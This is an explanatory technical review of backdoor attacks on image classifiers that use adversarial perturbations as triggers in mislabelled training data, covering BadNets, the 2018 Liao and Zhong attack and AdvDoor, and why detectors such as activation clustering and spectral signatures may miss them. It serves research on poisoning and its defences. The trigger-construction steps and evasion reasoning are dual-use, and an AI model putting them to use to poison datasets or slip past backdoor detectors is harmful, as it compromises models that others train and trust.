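# Adversarial perturbations as backdoor triggers in mislabelled training data: AdvDoor and related attacks

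## Backdoors, false labels and adversarial perturbations

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but gives an output of the attacker's choice whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually do this by data poisoning, which means altering a small part of the training data without changing the training process. In early attacks on image classifiers, the trigger was a sticker or a coloured square. AdvDoor, an attack published in 2021, instead uses an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern that the attacker computes from a trained network so that adding it to an image pushes the network towards a wrong class. The attacker adds the pattern to some training images and labels them with that wrong class.

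Nearly all of this research concerns image classifiers, and much of it uses small datasets. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Results from such data may not hold for large image models, and they provide even less evidence about text models.

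### Poisoning with a false label

Most later work starts from an example in *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They used 8,612 images of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of stop signs in some pictures, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained a network on the original and altered pictures together. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. On pictures without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so someone who tested it only on ordinary pictures would have had little reason to suspect it. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

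In symbols, let x be a training image, y its true label, v the trigger, and t the target class, meaning the class that the attacker wants the model to output. Poisoning makes the change

(x, y) → (x + v, t)

for a small set of images. The plus sign means that the attacker adds v to x pixel by pixel and cuts off any value outside the permitted range. (A patch overwrites pixels, so strictly its v differs a little from image to image. For a single fixed perturbation the notation is exact.)

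Training needs no modification. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, as a sum of two parts:

Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(x + v), t) over the poisoned images

Here f is the network and L is the ordinary classification loss. Training can reduce the second part only if the network learns to detect something that the poisoned images share and the clean ones lack, such as the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

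The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 1% means 500 of them. All 500 carry the target class's label, so they make up a larger share of the images with that label, about one in eleven if they come from the other nine classes.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from non-target classes that the model puts in the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

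ASR = Pr[ f(x + v) = t | y ≠ t ]

with a general trigger function where x + v stands here. The condition y ≠ t leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, since a model that calls a triggered bird a bird has made no mistake. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without a trigger. An attacker wants it to stay close to that of a model trained on clean data.

The stop-sign attack is one-to-one, meaning it is meant to make the model classify images of one source class, "stop", as one target class. A many-to-one attack is meant to do this with images of every class except the target. Success rates for the two kinds are not directly comparable, because a one-to-one figure normally counts only test images from the source class. A one-to-one result can also depend on the pair of classes. The pair hardly mattered when Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs of MNIST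 digits with a single bright pixel as the trigger, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the triggered images.

All of these are dirty-label attacks (some papers write "corrupted-label" or "poison-label"), in which the altered training examples also get a false label. In a clean-label attack the altered examples keep their correct label, which makes the attack much harder. When Turner and colleagues put the patch only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, the success rate passed 50% for just one class. Their explanation is that a network can recognise a correctly labelled bird by its appearance, so training does little to connect the patch with the label. If a picture of a frog is labelled "bird", only the patch reliably predicts the label.

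### Adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations require no access to the training data of the model under attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a trained network misclassify an image. They posed the search as a constrained optimisation. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the r that will

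minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where m is the number of pixel values. The first condition demands the wrong answer and the second keeps every pixel valid. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought the accuracy of the attacked networks down to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, still allowed 51% correct answers.

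Later work usually fixes the size in advance and makes the wrong answer as likely as possible:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Papers write it as a fraction of 255, the top of the usual brightness scale, so a budget of 16/255 lets each colour value move by 16 steps, or about 6% of the range. The standard method for finding the perturbation is projected gradient descent, which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss for class t, pulls back any pixel that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

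A perturbation of this sort belongs to one image. A backdoor trigger should work on any image the attacker picks, and for that the attacker can use a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), one perturbation that works on many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked for a single v that meets two constraints:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and Pr[ f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ

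Here ξ is the budget and δ, which earlier denoted a perturbation, is the share of images on which v may fail. With ξ set at 10 steps out of 255, they computed a perturbation for each of six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each perturbation changed its network's answer on 78% to 94% of images not used to compute it.

Any wrong answer satisfies the second constraint. A targeted universal adversarial perturbation (TUAP) must instead produce a chosen answer, f(x + v) = t, on as many images as possible. AdvDoor uses this kind of perturbation as its trigger. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) showed that TUAPs are easy to find on unpoisoned networks. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with 5% of the average image's norm caused more than 80% of test images to be classified as the chosen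 class, including the 10% that already belonged to it. On ImageNet, with 6% of the norm, the rate was 29% to 74%, depending on the network and the class, compared with less than 1% for random patterns. The targeted perturbations also seemed to reflect the shapes of objects in the target class, so they may contain something that the network treats as evidence for that class.

All these calculations require access to a network's gradients. An attacker who lacks this access to the victim model trains or downloads another network, called the surrogate model, computes the perturbation on it, and relies on the perturbation also working on the victim. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many of their perturbations also fooled networks with a different design, and even networks trained on separate data. But when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied universal perturbations computed on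 one of the six networks to another, the share of changed answers fell to between 39% and 74%.

### Why an adversarial trigger needs a no-poison baseline

An adversarial perturbation exploits a model that has already been trained, while a backdoor changes what the model learns during training. Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models" and distinguished them from flaws that an attacker introduces. A yellow square has no connection to a speed limit until poisoned training creates one, so an attacker could equally use another image as the trigger. Gu and colleagues also tried a flower and a picture of a bomb.

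A backdoor and a universal adversarial perturbation can be hard to tell apart in a trained model, because in both cases one pattern sends many images to one class. *TOP*, a 2021 paper on detecting backdoors, notes that models poisoned with certain triggers "essentially have a universal adversarial perturbation built into them". This makes the effect of poisoning hard to measure when the attacker uses an adversarial perturbation as the trigger. Suppose a victim model puts 95% of triggered images in the target class. Some of those images would have been put there without any poisoning, because the trigger was computed to push images into that class, and the success rate alone is not enough to work out how many.

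The remedy is a no-poison baseline, the success rate of the same perturbation on a model trained on clean data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, measured this baseline on CIFAR-10 in a many-to-one attack. They trained two clean networks with the same architecture but different random initializations, computed perturbations on one, and tested them on the other. Then they poisoned 1% of the training set, trained a new network on it, and tested again. They did the same with a BadNets-style patch.

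| Trigger | ASR, clean training | ASR, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 74.82% | 99.91% |
| Patch | 0.52% | 99.87% |

The two attacks have similar success rates in the right-hand column, but poisoning added 99 percentage points to the patch's success and only 25 to the perturbation's. Even so, it cut the perturbation's failures from about 25% of images to less than 0.1%. Both comparisons require the middle column. Huang and his co-authors computed a fresh perturbation for each image, so these are not figures for a TUAP, but a TUAP's success after poisoning also has to be compared with its success without poisoning.

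There is also no standard baseline to subtract. In a further test with a budget of 8/255, Huang and colleagues kept the victim's design fixed and changed the surrogate. The baseline was 75.5% when the surrogate had the same design as the victim and 40.9% when it was EfficientNet-B0, a quite different network. After poisoning, the rates were 96.5% and 81.6%. A useful baseline must therefore use the same surrogate, victim design and budget as the attack, and change only the training data.

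### What the attacker can do, and what gives the attack away

BadNets assumed a powerful attacker, the firm that a customer hires to train the model. Such a firm can change the training settings as well as the data, and Gu and colleagues changed both in some of their digit experiments. AdvDoor and the related attacks assume a weaker attacker, who can alter images and labels in the training set but does not run the training. Once the model is in use, this attacker can add the trigger to an input. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible route in which the attacker uploads a poisoned dataset to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, and a victim downloads it and trains on it as usual.

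Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, had shown that such an attacker can succeed without knowing the victim's model or training data. Adding around 50 mislabelled pictures to a face-recognition set of about 600,000 gave a success rate above 90%. An attacker who uses an adversarial trigger also needs a surrogate model, and therefore some images like the victim's. Many papers assume the attacker has even more. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023), for instance, assumes access to the victim's training set. According to Guo and colleagues, triggers of this type also work only on digital images, so an attacker can't stick one on a road sign as they could a Post-it note.

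Unlike a hired firm, the weaker attacker also has to worry that the victim, who holds the training data, may look at it. Visible patches with false labels hold up poorly under inspection. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images in this way, then tried a crude search for them. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, used it to compute the loss of every image in the poisoned set, and looked through those with the highest loss, where the label seemed least likely. About 20 of the top 300 were poisoned, while a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The search missed most of the poisoned images, but 20 wrongly labelled pictures with the same black-and-white pattern in the corner are enough to expose the attack.

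A faint perturbation removes the repeated pattern that an inspector could spot. It may also weaken the search by loss, which Turner and his co-authors tried only on patches. The attacker computes the perturbation to make the false label look likely to a network, so a clean classifier may well be fooled too, though a person would still see a frog in the picture labelled "bird". Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) objected that earlier triggers were too easy to see. In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, they used perturbations that are hard to notice but kept the false labels.

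## The first attack: Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018

The attack by Liao and colleagues is the earliest one described here that uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger. Cong Liao and Haoti Zhong, of Pennsylvania State University, are joint first authors. Liao's name comes first on the 2018 preprint, but Zhong's comes first on the version published at a security conference in March 2020, so many later papers cite the work as "Zhong et al." Guo and colleagues do so in their overview, where they note that AdvDoor explores "a similar idea".

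The paper also compares two faint triggers. One is a fixed grid of dots, which an attacker can draw without any network or data, and the other is a perturbation that the attacker computes on a surrogate model. Both are used with false labels and the same budget, so the comparison should show how much computing the perturbation helps.

### Making the two triggers

To make the grid, the attacker divides the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, picks one position at random, and brightens the pixel at that position in every block by the same amount, which was 10 steps out of 255 in most of the experiments. Liao and colleagues reasoned that a convolutional network would learn a repeated pattern quickly because its filters respond to small local patterns.

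The computed trigger is a TUAP of a narrow kind, because the attacker builds it from images of one source class and intends it only for that class. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation v of zero and take the source-class images one at a time.
2. If the surrogate already puts x + v in the target class, move on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra step that brings x + v to the boundary of the target class.
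4. Add this step to v and clip every value of v to the budget.

Liao and colleagues adapted this loop from the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for universal perturbations. The original loop moves images toward the nearest decision boundary, whichever class lies beyond it, and stops once v changes enough of the network's predictions. The 2018 version moves them toward one chosen class and stops after a fixed number of passes through the images, even if v does not yet work.

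Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had already worked out how to find the step for a single image. A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Let f now stand for the score gap, which is the target class's score minus the source class's, and let w be the gradient of this gap, a list of how fast it grows as each pixel value rises. While the network still favours the source class, f is negative. The smallest step that brings it to zero is

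r = (|f| / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of w's entries. The step points along w because any movement at right angles to w would make the perturbation longer without changing the gap. The fraction in front sets the length. (The pseudocode in the 2018 paper omits the final w, which would leave a single number where a direction is needed. Since Liao and colleagues say they follow DeepFool, this is presumably a slip.)

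Suppose an image has only two pixels, with w = (3, 4) and a gap of −5. Since ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, the step is 5/25 times (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8). It raises the gap by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, just enough to close it. Now suppose each pixel can change by at most 0.5. Clipping turns the step into (0.5, 0.5), which raises the gap by only 3.5 and leaves it at −1.5. No other perturbation within the limit does better, because both pixels have already changed as much as they can in the direction that raises the gap. The network still puts the image in the source class, and poisoned training has to raise the gap by the remaining 1.5.

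The formula is exact only if the scores are linear in the pixel values. In a real network w changes from point to point, so the attacker takes a step, recomputes f and w, and repeats. Clipping after the step can also leave part of the budget unused at first. With w = (1, 4) and the same gap, the first clipped step is about (0.29, 0.5), and the first pixel needs two more passes to reach its limit. *DeepFool* also gives a step for a per-pixel limit, which moves all pixels by the same amount, but Liao and colleagues used the ordinary step and clipped it.

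They thought v only had to move the source images closer to the decision boundary, even if the surrogate's classification didn't change, because the victim would then learn from the false labels to misclassify images containing v.

### The traffic-sign experiment

The main experiment used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 classes. Liao and colleagues resized the images to 32 by 32 pixels and added five rotated, rescaled or shifted copies of each training image, for a total of 235,254 training images. They chose five pairs of source and target classes, some similar and some not. In one pair, the attacker wanted the network to classify "keep right" signs as "keep left", and in another, "no entry" signs as "ahead only". Each attack was one-to-one, and the results are averages over the five pairs. The victim was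 a small network with three convolutional layers, and the surrogate was a similarly small network with a different design.

In one version of the attack, the attacker knew the training data. In the other, the attacker had only a separate tenth of the images, 23,520 of them, and used these both to train the surrogate and to make the poisoned examples. The attacker never had access to the victim model. With a budget of 10/255, the success rates were:

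| Trigger and attacker's knowledge | 4,000 poisoned images | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed, training data unknown | 88.13% | 90.61% | 89.13% | 91.60% |
| Grid, training data unknown | 22.02% | 48.02% | 54.48% | 50.85% |
| Computed, training data known | 94.84% | 96.58% | 97.15% | 97.64% |
| Grid, training data known | 72.14% | 62.86% | 93.21% | 88.22% |

The computed trigger outperformed the grid in every column, and it always lowered the victim model's clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The gap between the triggers was 35 to 66 points when the attacker did not know the training data, but shrank to 4 points at 8,000 poisoned images when the attacker did. Liao and colleagues call 88.22% the grid's best result and conclude that it stayed just under 90%, but their table includes a result of 93.21%. The grid's success rate was also erratic, falling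 by 9 points when the number of poisoned images rose from 4,000 to 6,000, then rising by 30 at 8,000. Each average covers only five class pairs, so small differences in this table mean little.

Liao and colleagues suggest that the grid did so badly when the training data were unknown because a network needs to see a fixed pattern on many different images, or it will memorise the poisoned images instead of learning the pattern. The dataset sizes are consistent with this explanation. The attacker's 23,520 images contain about 550 per class on average, so a set of 10,000 poisoned images from one source class must include many repeats. An attacker who knows the training data has about ten times as many images to draw on. Variety seems to matter less for the computed trigger, perhaps because the network already responds somewhat to the pattern.

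The attacker's images were also less separate from the victim's than "unknown" suggests. Liao and colleagues appear to have split the set after adding the altered copies. If so, the attacker may well have had a rotated copy of a picture in the victim's training set.

Liao and colleagues also tested an attacker who poisons an update to an existing model. They trained the victim model on half the data, then continued training on the other half while adding 4 to 10 poisoned images to each batch of 128. When the attacker knew neither the data nor the model, the computed trigger succeeded 93.12% of the time with 10 poisoned images per batch and 85.05% with 4. The grid succeeded 80.64% and 51.47% of the time, and it reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points, compared with about 1 point or less for the computed trigger. Liao and colleagues note that once the poisoning stops, further updates with clean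 data gradually remove the backdoor.

The update tests also let them compare triggers computed on the victim model's earlier version with triggers computed on a surrogate. The attack worked with a surrogate, and they judged the gain from using the earlier version to be small. That holds for most of their results, but when the attacker knew the training data and poisoned 4 images per batch, using the earlier version raised the success rate from 86.36% to 94.01%.

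The preprint's abstract reports over 90% success with a poisoning rate of "around 1%", even for an attacker who knows neither the data nor the model. When Liao and colleagues trained a model from scratch, the lowest rate they tried with such an attacker was 1.9% (4,000 images in 211,734), and the success rate was 88.13%. The closest match to the abstract's claim is an update test with 6 poisoned images per batch, for which they gave the poisoning rate as 1.4% and the success rate as 90.03%. They appear to have calculated the 1.4% by dividing 1,500 poisoned images, 6 in each of 250 batches, by all the data set aside for updating, much of which the model had not yet seen. The poisoned share of the batches themselves was nearer 5%. The abstract they published in 2020 mentions only "a small injection rate".

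### How much of the success came from poisoning

In an appendix, Liao and colleagues added the computed trigger to test images of the source class without poisoning the training data. At 10/255, the budget of the main experiment, the model classified 1.6% of the images as the target class. The rate was 28.38% at 20/255 and 74.68% at 30/255, and it passed 90% only at 40/255. They used these figures to explain why an attacker would turn to poisoning, since a perturbation strong enough to work alone would be easy to see.

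The same figures also provide a very low no-poison baseline. If 1.6% holds for the victim network, poisoning accounts for 90 of the 91.6 percentage points that the computed trigger reached with 10,000 images, a far larger share than in the CIFAR-10 test by Huang and colleagues. The comparison is inexact, however, because the appendix does not specify which network Liao and colleagues used to obtain the 1.6% figure.

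The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked far better on ImageNet with the same budget, but any wrong label counted as a success. The classifier assigned most of the perturbed images to a few "dominant labels", which the algorithm had not been set to target. An attacker who needs one particular label, such as "keep left", cannot count on it being among them. The 2018 procedure may also have been a weak way of finding targeted perturbations. Hirano and Takemoto's TUAPs worked much better a year later, although the data and the measure of size were different.

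Guo and colleagues describe the trigger as a perturbation that makes the surrogate classify every source image as the target class. The loop is meant to produce such a perturbation, but the appendix suggests that it rarely does at 10/255. The trigger in these experiments was closer to the one in the two-pixel example, where clipping kept the image from crossing the boundary.

### Whether the grid was a fair rival

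Liao and colleagues limited both triggers to the same maximum change per pixel, but the grid changes only one pixel in four, while the computed trigger can change all of them. At a limit of 10/255, the grid alters the image by an average of 2.5 steps per pixel, and the computed trigger by up to 10. Some of the computed trigger's advantage may come from changing the image more.

In an update test with 10 poisoned images per batch, Liao, Zhong and colleagues varied the budget from 4/255 to 10/255 and found that the computed trigger at 6/255 did about as well as the grid at 10/255. The computed trigger therefore needed a smaller maximum change for similar success, but its average change could still have been more than twice the grid's.

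The grid also did much better on CIFAR-10. Liao and colleagues started from a public pre-trained VGG-16 network, assumed that the attacker knew the training data, and tried to make the network classify aeroplanes as birds. With 10 poisoned images per batch and a budget of 10/255, both triggers reached success rates above 98%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.5%. During training, clean accuracy first dropped by about 8%, then recovered to around 93% while the attack's success rate fell to 10%. The success rate climbed past 98% only after more batches.

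On MNIST, the researchers tested only the grid, because it already worked almost every time. With 10 poisoned images in a training set of 55,000, a grid that changed pixels by one brightness step out of 255 made the network classify nearly every triggered 0 as a 2, with no loss of clean accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the digits' simple shapes and plain backgrounds, against which even a tiny regular pattern stands out. The evidence that the computed trigger is better therefore comes from one dataset, and mostly from tests in which the attacker did not know the training data.

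*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to generalise from this grid to all fixed patterns. Its trigger alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, and under the paper's assumptions a checkerboard is exactly the pattern that departs furthest from this regularity. It can be constructed without a network or any data. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10/255, adding it to 20 of the 50,000 training images, all 20 correctly labelled, gave a success rate of 95.72% in a many-to-one attack. The same pattern succeeded at most 5.20% of the time on clean models, so nearly all of the attack's success came from training on those 20 images.

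The choice of fixed pattern mattered a great deal in Yang and colleagues' tests. A faint sinusoidal wave succeeded on only 0.36% of images under the same conditions. Computing the trigger didn't help either, at least at this very low poisoning rate. Narcissus, an attack that optimises its trigger on a surrogate, reached 0.53%, even though Yang and colleagues gave it a surrogate of the same design as the victim. The checkerboard alters every pixel, so it uses the budget more fully than the 2018 grid did. These results show that an attacker can get a strong, faint trigger without computing an adversarial perturbation. They are for correctly labelled images and a different network, so they don't show that a checkerboard would have beaten the computed trigger on traffic signs.

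### Visibility, blur and noise

Liao and colleagues measured the triggers' visibility with software rather than human viewers. They compared perceptual hashes, 64-bit fingerprints that change little when an image keeps its overall appearance. The hashes of images with the grid at 10/255 matched those of the originals by 99.5%, and the hashes of images with the computed trigger at 6/255 matched by 99.1%. The two patterns had about the same amount of fine detail on average, but the grid's was far more concentrated in certain frequencies, as expected from a pattern that repeats every two pixels. They considered this a disadvantage of the grid, since a detector could find such a pattern more easily.

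They then tried two simple defences on models poisoned during an update, both of which alter each test image before it enters the network. One was a 5 by 5 Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The blur hardly affected the grid trigger but cut the success of the computed trigger by 34.6%, while clean accuracy fell by about 1%. They explain that blurring damages the fine structure of the computed perturbation, which then no longer pushes images across the boundary. They again used unequal budgets, 10/255 for the grid and 6/255 for the computed trigger, so that the two would start from a similar success rate. A computed trigger at 10/255 might have held up better.

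The grid's survival is harder to explain. Unless the blur was very weak, it should have smoothed a grid with a two-pixel spacing into an almost even brightening of 2.5 steps. Perhaps the network had learned to respond to that brightening too, but Liao and colleagues did not investigate.

The other defence added random noise of up to 20 steps in either direction to every pixel. This is twice the largest change allowed for the grid trigger and more than three times that allowed for the computed trigger, yet it did little to weaken either. Blurring therefore looks like the better defence, but Liao and colleagues point out that an attacker who expects the victim to blur test images can blur the poisoned training images too, so that the network learns the blurred trigger. They report no test of this.

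They also considered defences that examine the training set or the trained network. They suggested looking at the network's internal responses to images labelled as the target class, where poisoned and genuine images might form two separate clusters, but left this for future work. They thought the simpler defence of counting labels would have limited success, because the defender needs to know how common each class ought to be and the attacker can keep the number of poisoned images down. Their own main experiment, however, used many poisoned images. The victim's training set had about 4,900 images per class on average, so 10,000 poisoned images would outnumber the genuine ones in an average target class by two to one, and even 4,000 would nearly double the size of the class.

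## AdvDoor, 2021

Liao and colleagues tested only simple defences, but Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2021) focused mainly on detection in *AdvDoor*. They observed that attackers normally use a patch as the trigger and that existing detectors find patches easily. They proposed that a TUAP would "hide the anomalies in DL [deep learning] models" and so confuse the detectors.

Quan Zhang and three of the five co-authors worked at Tsinghua University, and the other two worked at Tianjin University and WeBank, a Chinese online bank. They presented the attack in July 2021 at a software testing conference. The organisers also list AdvDoor among the accepted artifacts (ISSTA, 2021), which are code, data or other supporting material that reviewers have examined. The list does not show whether the reviewers only confirmed that the material was available or also checked that it supported the paper's main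 claims.

The attack follows the same outline as the 2018 attack. Abad and colleagues, who later reran AdvDoor, classify it as a dirty-label attack with a universal adversarial perturbation. The attacker computes a TUAP on a clean surrogate model, adds it to chosen training images and gives them the target label. The victim then trains on the poisoned data. Lederer and colleagues describe an attack of this type in which the attacker poisons images from only one source class. The AdvDoor abstract does not specify whether Zhang and colleagues also poisoned only one class.

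### The reported results

Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of around 98%. They compare how often detectors caught AdvDoor and a patch backdoor:

| What the detectors caught | Patch | AdvDoor |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | all | around 37% |
| Poisoned training images | more than 80% | less than 29% |

These figures come from the paper's abstract, which doesn't specify the detector, dataset, network, perturbation budget or poisoning rate. They summarise results over unspecified conditions, so they can't be compared with the traffic-sign results of Liao and colleagues.

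The statement that AdvDoor "can bypass state-of-the-art backdoor detection methods" is a generous reading of the measured detection rates, because detectors still caught more than a third of the poisoned models. If each poisoned model had an independent 37% chance of being detected, an attacker who poisoned three would have a 75% chance of having at least one detected. But the chances may not be independent. The detectors could have caught every model in some set-ups and none in others, in which case an attacker would want to know which set-up the victim uses.

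Even a low detection rate on the training images may be enough to expose the attack. A 1% attack on CIFAR-10 uses 500 poisoned images, so a detector that caught 29% would flag 145 of them. Because the poisoned images have no visible pattern, the defender would have to notice the wrong labels, which would be harder if the detector also flagged many genuine images.

The patch backdoor could also survive a clean-up that looks successful in the table. If a detector removed 80% of 500 patched images, 100 would remain, and Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 to plant a backdoor in a much larger dataset. To check whether the backdoor survived, a defender has to retrain on the remaining images and measure the attack's success rate again.

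The abstract gives a 98% success rate but no matching figure for a model trained without poisoned data, so it isn't clear how much of that success came from poisoning. The missing baseline also matters for interpreting the detection rates. If a clean model already puts most triggered images in the target class, poisoning has less to change, and the poisoned model may be hard to detect partly because it differs so little from a clean one.

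Zhang and colleagues also claim that people cannot see the trigger. *Hide and Seek* (2022), a study of how stealthy various attacks are, includes AdvDoor and quotes its description of the trigger as "small magnitude and human imperceptible". The detection rates provide no evidence for this claim, because a trigger can be invisible to people and obvious to software, or the reverse.

### Which detectors could have produced these figures

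*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* sorts defences into three groups by what the defender inspects: the trained network before use, the training set for suspicious examples, or each input once the network is in service. The abstract's figure for models fits the first group, and its figure for data fits the second.

Researchers often test backdoor attacks against three detectors that were available before 2021. Activation clustering and spectral signatures search the training set, while Neural Cleanse inspects the trained model. Zhang and colleagues could have used any of them, but in the abstract they mention only "existing powerful detection methods". Each detector depends on an assumption that holds for a patch but may fail for a faint pattern that covers the whole image and pushes it towards the class of its false label. The explanations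 that follow are inferences from how the detectors work, and there is no test of them in AdvDoor's abstract.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, a 2018 paper, introduced what its authors believed was the first way to find such poisoned data without any trusted data. They tested it on two image datasets and one text dataset. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, then examines its last hidden layer. This layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called activations, from which the network computes its class scores. The procedure for one label, say "bird", is:

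1. Pass every training image labelled "bird" through the network and record its activations.
2. Divide the images into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm picks two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments settle.
3. Check whether the two clusters are truly distinct.
4. If they are, remove the smaller one and retrain.

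The defender repeats this for every label. The third step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters whether or not the data contain poison, as Guo and colleagues point out. One common check is the silhouette score. For a single image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and b its average distance to the images in the other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

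and the defender averages it over all the images. If a is 1 and b is 5, the score is 0.8, which indicates two well-separated groups. If b is only 1.2, the score is about 0.17, and k-means has probably cut a single group in two.

A patch makes the groups distinct because the network classifies genuine birds as "bird" by their appearance and poisoned frogs as "bird" by the patch, which produces different activations. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) states the assumption shared by activation clustering and spectral signatures: the internal representations of poisoned examples form a separate cluster, or are outliers, among the examples with the same label.

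A TUAP may violate this assumption. The attacker computes the perturbation to make the surrogate respond to a frog as it would to a bird. If the victim responds similarly, the activations of poisoned frogs move closer to those of genuine birds, and the two clusters overlap.

Some evidence for this comes from unpoisoned models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for "natural" triggers, patterns that act like backdoor triggers in a normally trained model. The researchers computed silhouette scores for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained images with a natural trigger. Many clean sets scored so high that activation clustering would have rated them more suspicious than the mixed ones. This held for triggers that worked on one class and for those that worked on all. Like a TUAP, a natural trigger exploits what a clean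 network has already learned. But a network poisoned with AdvDoor has also trained on the false labels and may have developed a separate response to the trigger, which clustering could detect, so these tests show the most favourable case for the attacker.

A trigger's faintness may also help it evade detection, whatever its pattern. According to Guo and colleagues, k-means can separate the poisoned images perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the trigger is visible, but it does badly on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single altered pixel. Researchers improved the result by replacing k-means with a Gaussian mixture model, which can also estimate the number of clusters. A single-pixel trigger requires no surrogate model or gradients, so an attack can defeat the k-means detector without an adversarial perturbation. The AdvDoor abstract compares the TUAP only with a patch. A comparison with a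 faint pattern that doesn't depend on the target class, such as the grid of Liao and colleagues, would also have been useful, because it could show how much of the evasion comes from the trigger's faintness and how much from its direction.

Removing the smaller cluster assumes that poisoned images are a minority of their class. The rule works when they make up one in eleven images, as in the 1% attack on CIFAR-10. But the largest traffic-sign attack by Liao and colleagues added 10,000 poisoned images to a target class of about 4,900 genuine ones. Even if clustering had separated the two groups perfectly, a defender following the rule would have discarded the genuine images and retrained on the poisoned ones.

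### Spectral signatures

Abad and colleagues count spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry published in 2018, among the first defences against backdoors. The method uses the same activations as activation clustering but gives each image a score instead of dividing the images into groups. For the images with a given label, the defender finds the direction in which the activations vary most. Let hᵢ be the activations of image i, h̄ the average over the class, and u this direction, scaled to length 1. The score is

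((hᵢ − h̄) · u)²

which measures how far the image lies from the average along u. The direction comes from a singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of numbers into its main patterns of variation. In the version that *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes, the defender removes the 15% of images that rank highest along this direction and retrains on the others.

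The method works if the difference between poisoned and genuine images is the largest source of variation in the class. Suppose a share p of the images is poisoned, the two groups' average activations are a distance D apart, and each group has variance σ² along the line between them. The total variance along that line is then

σ² + p(1 − p)D²

If p = 1/11 and σ² = 1, the total is nearly 4 at a distance of 6. Suppose the genuine birds also vary in some other respect, perhaps because some are flying and some are perched, with a variance of 2 in that direction. Since 4 is larger than 2, the direction u will follow the line between poisoned and genuine images. Along that line, the poisoned images lie about 5.5 units from the class average and the genuine ones only about 0.5, so the scores separate them well.

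If the trigger moves the poisoned images' activations halfway towards those of genuine birds, D falls to 3 and the variance along the line to about 1.7. The largest variation is now between flying and perched birds, so the scores rank the images by posture. The poisoned images don't stand out, although they are still three standard deviations from the genuine ones. A TUAP therefore only has to bring the poisoned images' activations close enough to those of genuine images that some natural difference causes more variation; the activations don't have to be identical. A patch doesn't tend to move a frog's activations towards those of a bird, except through what the network learns from the false labels.

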